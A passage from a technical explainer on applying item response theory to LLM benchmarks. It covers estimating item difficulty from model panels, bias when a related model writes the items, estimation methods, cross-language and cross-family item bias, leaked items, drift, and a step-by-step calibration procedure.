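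The PANCE results allow a rough comparison between text predictions and real responses, because those difficulties are in 1PL units. A prediction with a typical error of s carries information of about 1/s². Using only surface features, Xiong and colleagues had an error of 1.159, barely better than guessing the average, which gives information of 0.74. Adding the model comparisons and answers reduced the error to 1.006 and raised the information to 0.99. That gain of about 0.25 is what a single response adds when the test-taker's ability equals the item's difficulty. A predictor trained on models' responses might do better on familiar kinds of items, but a panel's responses would easily provide more information than these predictions did.

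One response from each of eight well-matched models adds 2.0 units of information. Together with the 0.74 units, this gives the difficulty estimate a standard error of 0.60, and the better text prediction lowers it only to 0.58. If the models' abilities are already known from older items, the evaluator can hold them fixed to put the new items on the same scale as the old ones.

A panel of models is therefore the best start when the evaluator can afford it and keep the items private. Running open models on the evaluator's own computers keeps the items private, but these models are weaker than the best commercial ones, and different items may be hard for them. Predicting difficulty from an item's text makes more sense as a first filter, for example to pick 500 items worth testing from 10,000 drafts.

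### When the writer resembles the models it tests

If a language model writes the items, they may be easier or harder for other models in its family than for unrelated models. Models in a family often share training data and tendencies, so they may easily recognise a harmful request that the writing model phrases in its typical way. The writing model may also never produce the requests that the whole family fails to recognise as harmful.

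Item response theory can't detect such an advantage from the generated items alone. Suppose two of eight models belong to the writer's family, and every generated item is one unit easier for them than for unrelated models of the same true ability. With the average ability fixed at zero, the 1PL estimates each difficulty 0.25 too low, the two related models' abilities 0.75 too high and the other models' abilities 0.25 too low. It fits the data as well as it would if the two models really were more able. Adding items from the same writer would shrink the standard errors but leave these biases in place.

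GETA is vulnerable to this problem because its generator is a LLaMA model and so are three of its eight test-takers, counting Orca-2-13B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-2. LLaMA-2-7B's rise from last to first on bias might be due to its relation to the generator, but Orca-2-13B came last under GETA, and the cautious training of LLaMA-2's chat models could explain the rise equally well. GETA also uses the eight models to set each item's difficulty, then scores the same models based on those difficulties. Truong and colleagues compared a Llama writer with a Mistral one and found similar correlations with the original test, but correlations over eight models could easily be similar even if one or two of the models had an advantage.

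A capable writer may also misjudge what is hard for weaker models. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 sort reading and writing questions into easy, medium and hard. It labelled 57% of the hard questions as easy and only 5% as hard. Wang and colleagues advise caution in asking such models for items of a set difficulty.

The best protection against a family advantage is to include items written by people and have models from several families write the rest. If a model's θ is a full unit higher on items written by its own family than on the human-written ones, and unrelated models show no such gap, the evaluator should exclude the family's own items when scoring that family.

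## How many models are needed, and when the estimates fail

A panel of eight models can give a rough first estimate of an item's difficulty, but a small panel can't support much more. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that with 15 models, a 1PL fit worked and ranked the models in the same order as their scores, but a 2PL fit never converged. The 2PL ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 and the difficulty estimates from −31.9 to 25.2, on a scale where most values should lie within about 3 of zero.

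A penalty kept the discriminations in that fit small, with a mean of 0.67. But the predictions depend only on a(θ − b), so the fitting program could still make them change steeply by spreading out the abilities and difficulties. A prior on discrimination therefore needs to be combined with something that fixes the scale, usually a standard normal prior on ability. The paper cites the classical advice to have at least 200 test-takers for a stable 2PL fit.

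### What more models improve

An item's parameters are estimated from its column of the response matrix, and a model's ability from its row. Adding models therefore makes the item parameters more precise, while adding items makes the abilities more precise. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found in simulations with a fixed number of items that going from 200 to 5,000 models improved the item parameters but left the accuracy of the abilities about the same.

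Fisher information gives the best-case precision for estimates of the item parameters. The standard errors below assume that the models' abilities are known, follow a standard normal distribution, and fully explain how the models' results are related. The difficulty columns use the 1PL.

| Models | Difficulty, average item (b = 0) | Difficulty, hard item (b = 2) | Discrimination, average item (a = 1) |
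|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

With 12 models, an item whose true discrimination is 1 could easily be estimated at 0.3 or 1.7. With 200 models, the 95% interval still runs from about 0.6 to 1.4, which is narrow enough to tell items with high discrimination from items with low discrimination, but not to rank the high ones.

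The order of the difficulties settles with fewer models. In the confidence experiments on maths problems, agreement on the order between two groups of four models was 0.85 on one dataset and 0.52 on the other. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, fitted the 2PL to two random groups of 500 models, and the difficulties correlated at 0.992. Kordi and colleagues got nearly the same order from a random quarter of their models, though that was still more than a thousand models. *RIDE* reports a rank correlation of 1.00 after adding two weaker models to a panel of 35, but both fits included the same data from those 35 models, so a large change was unlikely.

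### Four ways to fit the same matrix

The estimation method also affects the results. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, 2026) tested four methods on simulated response matrices, where the true parameters are known. They based the simulations on the item parameters and ability distributions of six benchmarks, used three common IRT models, and covered 18,000 conditions.

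- Marginal maximum likelihood is the standard method described at the start, which averages over an assumed distribution of abilities. It repeats the averaging until the estimates settle, which takes longer as the benchmark grows.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws thousands of complete sets of parameter values, favouring sets that fit both the responses and the priors. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain each parameter is, but producing enough draws is slow when there are thousands of items.
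- Variational inference replaces that complicated distribution with a simple one, often a separate normal curve for each parameter, and adjusts the curves to match it as closely as possible. It is fast, but separate curves ignore how errors in different parameters go together, so the intervals are often too narrow.
- The pseudo-Siamese estimator is PSN-IRT, the pair of neural networks that Zhou and colleagues used to audit 11 benchmarks. It gives a single value for each parameter, without an interval.

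Classical estimators, which usually means the first two methods, could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable ones could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when the panel of models was small or their abilities were not normally distributed. Real panels often have both problems, because leaderboards contain clusters of models built on the same few base models. A method fast enough for a large benchmark may therefore give unreliable estimates with the models available.

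On real data, estimates can depend heavily on the fitting method. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) fitted data from about 100 models twice, once with variational inference in the py-irt package and once with a method that finds the most probable parameter values given the responses and priors. The 1PL difficulties from the two methods had an average rank correlation of 0.93, but the 2PL discriminations correlated at only 0.13. Under the 3PL, even the difficulties were unrelated (−0.06). An evaluator looking for the most discriminating items would have picked almost unrelated sets, depending on the software. Dhar and colleagues attribute the disagreement to py-irt's prior outweighing the data. The package also did much worse than the other methods in the simulations that varied the number of models.

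### Why the best items look better than they are

Even with a sound method, the items with the highest fitted discrimination usually discriminate less well than their estimates suggest. The split-half test that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used to check their priors measures this drop. The table shows how much discrimination the top 25 items, chosen using one half of the models, kept in the other half, averaged over ten random splits.

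| Benchmark | Discrimination kept, no priors | Discrimination kept, with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Selecting the items with the highest estimated discrimination favors items whose estimates are too high by chance. Suppose 85 models answer 400 items that all have a true discrimination of 1. The standard error is about 0.29, so the 25 highest estimates will average about 1.56. When the same 25 items are estimated on a second group of models, they will average 1.0, only 64% of the first average. Without priors the drop can be much larger, because an item that happens to separate the models perfectly has no finite discrimination estimate.

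Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a log-normal prior on discrimination, which also keeps it positive. A high percentage in this test isn't enough to justify a prior, because one strong enough to set every discrimination to 1 would score 100% and make it impossible to choose between items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the parameter distribution unchanged. Their short tests also predicted the scores of held-out models better than random items did, which is stronger evidence that the selected items were useful.

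### What carries over to another language

Item parameters can be tested by estimating them again with a second group of models. A harder test is to estimate them again on translated items. Dhar and colleagues did this with MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in 11 languages, and Global MMLU, which has 400 exam questions in seven languages. They divided Global MMLU into six subject areas, which gave 53 response matrices across the two datasets, and fitted the 1PL, 2PL and 3PL to each matrix. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of languages.

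| Parameter | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (1PL) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Guessing floor (3PL) | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination (2PL) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Difficulty carried over moderately well between languages, but discrimination hardly did. Estimation noise explains little of the weak result for discrimination. When Dhar and colleagues split the models in half within each MGSM language and estimated discrimination from each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.61 on average. Correcting for that much noise, with the formulas used earlier for the confidence signals, would raise discrimination's correlation between languages only from 0.10 to about 0.14.

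Selecting items by discrimination appears to be a poor choice when the items will be used in another language. On Global MMLU, Dhar and colleagues chose half the items in one language and used them to rank unseen models in another. The typical rank correlation with the full test was 0.88 for items chosen with the 1PL, 0.78 with the 2PL and 0.73 with the 3PL. Choosing items by their pass rates did as well as the 1PL. On MGSM, all the methods reached about 0.95.

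### Items that are harder for one group

Low agreement between languages can come from differential item functioning (DIF), where an item is harder for one group of test-takers than for another group of the same ability. Here the groups are the same models answering in different languages. If a group fails more items only because its ability is lower, there is no DIF.

Suppose a model has an ability of 1 in English and 0 in Swahili. If an item has a difficulty of 0 in both languages, the model has a 73% chance of passing it in English and a 50% chance in Swahili. If models with an ability of 0 in Swahili instead pass it only 20% of the time, its difficulty in Swahili is about 1.4. The models' weaker Swahili then explains only part of the drop, and the translation has made the item itself harder.

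To detect this, the analyst must line up the two groups' scales using anchor items, which are assumed to be equally difficult for both groups. Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. Of the remaining items, 48% on MGSM and 32% on Global MMLU showed significant DIF relative to English. On Global MMLU, the share ranged from 21% for Spanish to 69% for Swahili. These percentages exclude the anchors, which were the most stable items, so the shares of all items would be lower. On MGSM, the 48% amounts to about 90 of the full 250 items.

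DIF can also occur between model families. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for it among Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi models on five benchmarks. After controlling for differences in several abilities, they kept the half of the items that least favoured particular families. They weighted these items to preserve each benchmark's mix of topics and difficulty, then used them to rank models from owners whose models were not used in the selection.

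The overall rankings barely changed, but many pairs of models with close scores swapped places. The table covers pairs from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Pairs reversed, low-DIF items | Pairs reversed, random items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

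On MMLU-Pro, the original order of a close pair of models predicted the new order only slightly better than chance. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks. Pairs from the same family also swapped more often than they did with random items, so differences between families explain only part of the effect. The new order is not necessarily more accurate, since an item can favour a family because that family has a real strength that the adjustment missed.

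### Putting intervals on abilities and items

Without uncertainty intervals, readers can't tell which differences in a ranking are meaningful. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) adds these intervals to PSN-IRT without retraining it. The method freezes each network except for its last layer, which turns learned features into an ability or a set of item parameters. It represents uncertainty in that layer's weights with a normal distribution centred on their trained values. The distribution is narrow if small changes to the weights make the fit much worse. Drawing many sets of weights from it gives a range of values for each ability and difficulty.

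Mandujano Reyes applied this to 12 models and 29,309 items from the data that Zhou and colleagues had released. Two kinds of conclusion became weaker:

- Of the 66 pairs of models, only two had a probability above 95% of being in a particular order.
- At the strongest model's ability, 88% of items had almost no Fisher information when calculated from single parameter values. Averaging over the uncertainty in difficulty reduced this to 6.5%, because some items might be closer to the model's ability than the single estimate implies.

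The averaged information was usually the better guide for choosing items, but random items reproduced the full ranking better in 19 of 20 comparisons. Mandujano Reyes compared the rankings with the one from the full set of items, which a random sample should reproduce well. Zhou and colleagues compared theirs with human votes, so this result doesn't refute their earlier finding that informative items ranked strong models well.

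The intervals on ability are probably too wide. The models' abilities ranged from −7.4 to 6.8, and a raw score on 29,309 independent items has a standard error of at most 0.3 percentage points, so raw scores would separate many more than two pairs of models. The predictions were also underconfident when Mandujano Reyes included the uncertainty from both networks. The method gives no interval for discrimination, which Mandujano Reyes held fixed because letting it vary together with difficulty made the predictions poorly calibrated.

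Paquin and Jain warn of the opposite problem with variational inference, which produced intervals that were too narrow. Intervals therefore need a separate check, such as testing on simulated data whether 95% intervals contain the true values about 95% of the time.

### Problems that a good fit doesn't reveal

#### Near copies

The formulas assume that ability alone explains why two models pass the same items. But the 1,000 models in Paquin and Jain's MMLU data include only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of base family and size. Related models share mistakes as well as abilities. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two Llama models, one built on the other's base model, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection did so 99.9% of the time.

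These links remain after a fit accounts for ability. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) fitted the 2PL to 24 models and compared what the fit left unexplained. Of the 276 pairs of models, two Phi models and two Llama models formed the two most strongly correlated pairs.

A standard formula from survey sampling gives an idea of the cost. If n models fall into groups of m, and r is the correlation between the unexplained parts of two results in the same group, then

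effective number of models = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For 1,000 models in 50 groups of 20, the effective number of models is about 208 if r = 0.2 and 95 if r = 0.5. The standard errors in the first table should use this number. Splitting the models at random doesn't expose the problem, because both halves contain members of the same families. The correlation of 0.992 between the two MMLU halves is therefore weak evidence about how difficult the items would be for a new family.

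#### Systematic judging errors

Random judging errors flatten an item's curve, but consistent errors can be mistaken for a property of the item. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 30% of the harmful answers to one request. A model that refuses half the time will then pass 65% of the time, and the item will look about 0.6 units easier than it is. If the judge prefers one developer's style of answer on every item, that developer's models will get higher ability estimates. Only rescoring a sample of responses with people or a different judge can reveal these consistent errors.

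#### Leaked items

An item that some models have seen in training is easier for them than for other models of the same ability, so a leak is a form of differential item functioning (DIF). Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, first tried to detect leaks by grouping models according to whether they came out before or after a benchmark. This approach failed because newer models are also more able. In the PSN-IRT data, 9 of the 11 benchmarks had no models old enough to serve as a clean comparison.

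They then compared each model's results on original items and reworded versions. This detected leaks in models known to have them. Training on the test items widened the gap between the two results by 19 percentage points on average, while training on legitimate data left it about the same. The comparison missed models that had trained on the reworded items, but comparing results on those items with results on newly written ones detected them.

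Among 47 public models, the rankings from original and reworded items correlated at 0.997. Leaks that most models share raise every score without changing the rankings much, but they can still distort estimates of item difficulty. If every model has memorised an item, its fitted difficulty will be too low, and the original response matrix will not show why.

#### Drift

When Hofmann and colleagues score a new model, they hold the item parameters fixed. If every item becomes easier for newer models by the same amount, the new model gets a higher ability estimate, as it should. The difficulties drift when some items become easier relative to others, for instance because developers have trained their models to refuse a particular kind of request.

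Suppose a safety test has 50 items, all with difficulties equal to a new model's true ability and discriminations of 1. If training has made ten of them two units easier, an estimate that uses the old parameters will overstate the model's ability by about 0.3. That bias is as large as the standard error the evaluator would report, which is 0.28.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested one commercial service twice, two months apart, and its results differed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with 2.0% expected from repeated testing. Responses collected over several months may therefore combine two models in one row.

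### A procedure for a calibration study

1. Choose varied models. Include several developers, sizes and release dates, with abilities near those of the models that the test will measure. Count families rather than checkpoints, and limit how many models share a base. For open models, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes tests that compare weights to detect whether two models are related. One of them linked a leaked Mistral model to Llama-2-70B.

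2. Fit the 1PL and the 2PL with priors on both the item parameters and the abilities. With fewer than about 100 effectively independent models, the standard error of a typical discrimination is above 0.26, so the 1PL is usually safer. Then simulate a new response matrix from the fitted parameters, refit it and compare the two sets, as *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) did. Poor recovery means that the data can't support the fit. Good recovery doesn't rule out near copies or judging errors, because the simulation assumes that the formula is correct.

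3. Test on held-out models. Leave out whole families, predict their responses, and compare the results with predictions from plain pass rates. If the aim is a short test, compare it with random items of the same number.

4. Refit on halves. Split the models by developer as well as at random, and check how well the difficulties, the discriminations and the list of best items agree.

5. Report intervals for abilities and item parameters. Resampling whole families and refitting each time gives intervals that allow for near copies. Have people rescore a sample of responses, and publish the judge's error rate with the results.

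6. Recalibrate on a schedule, such as once for each new generation of models. Keep some items private, give them to both old and new models, and use those whose relative difficulty has stayed the same to link the scales. Read any item that has moved before deciding whether to update its difficulty or replace it.
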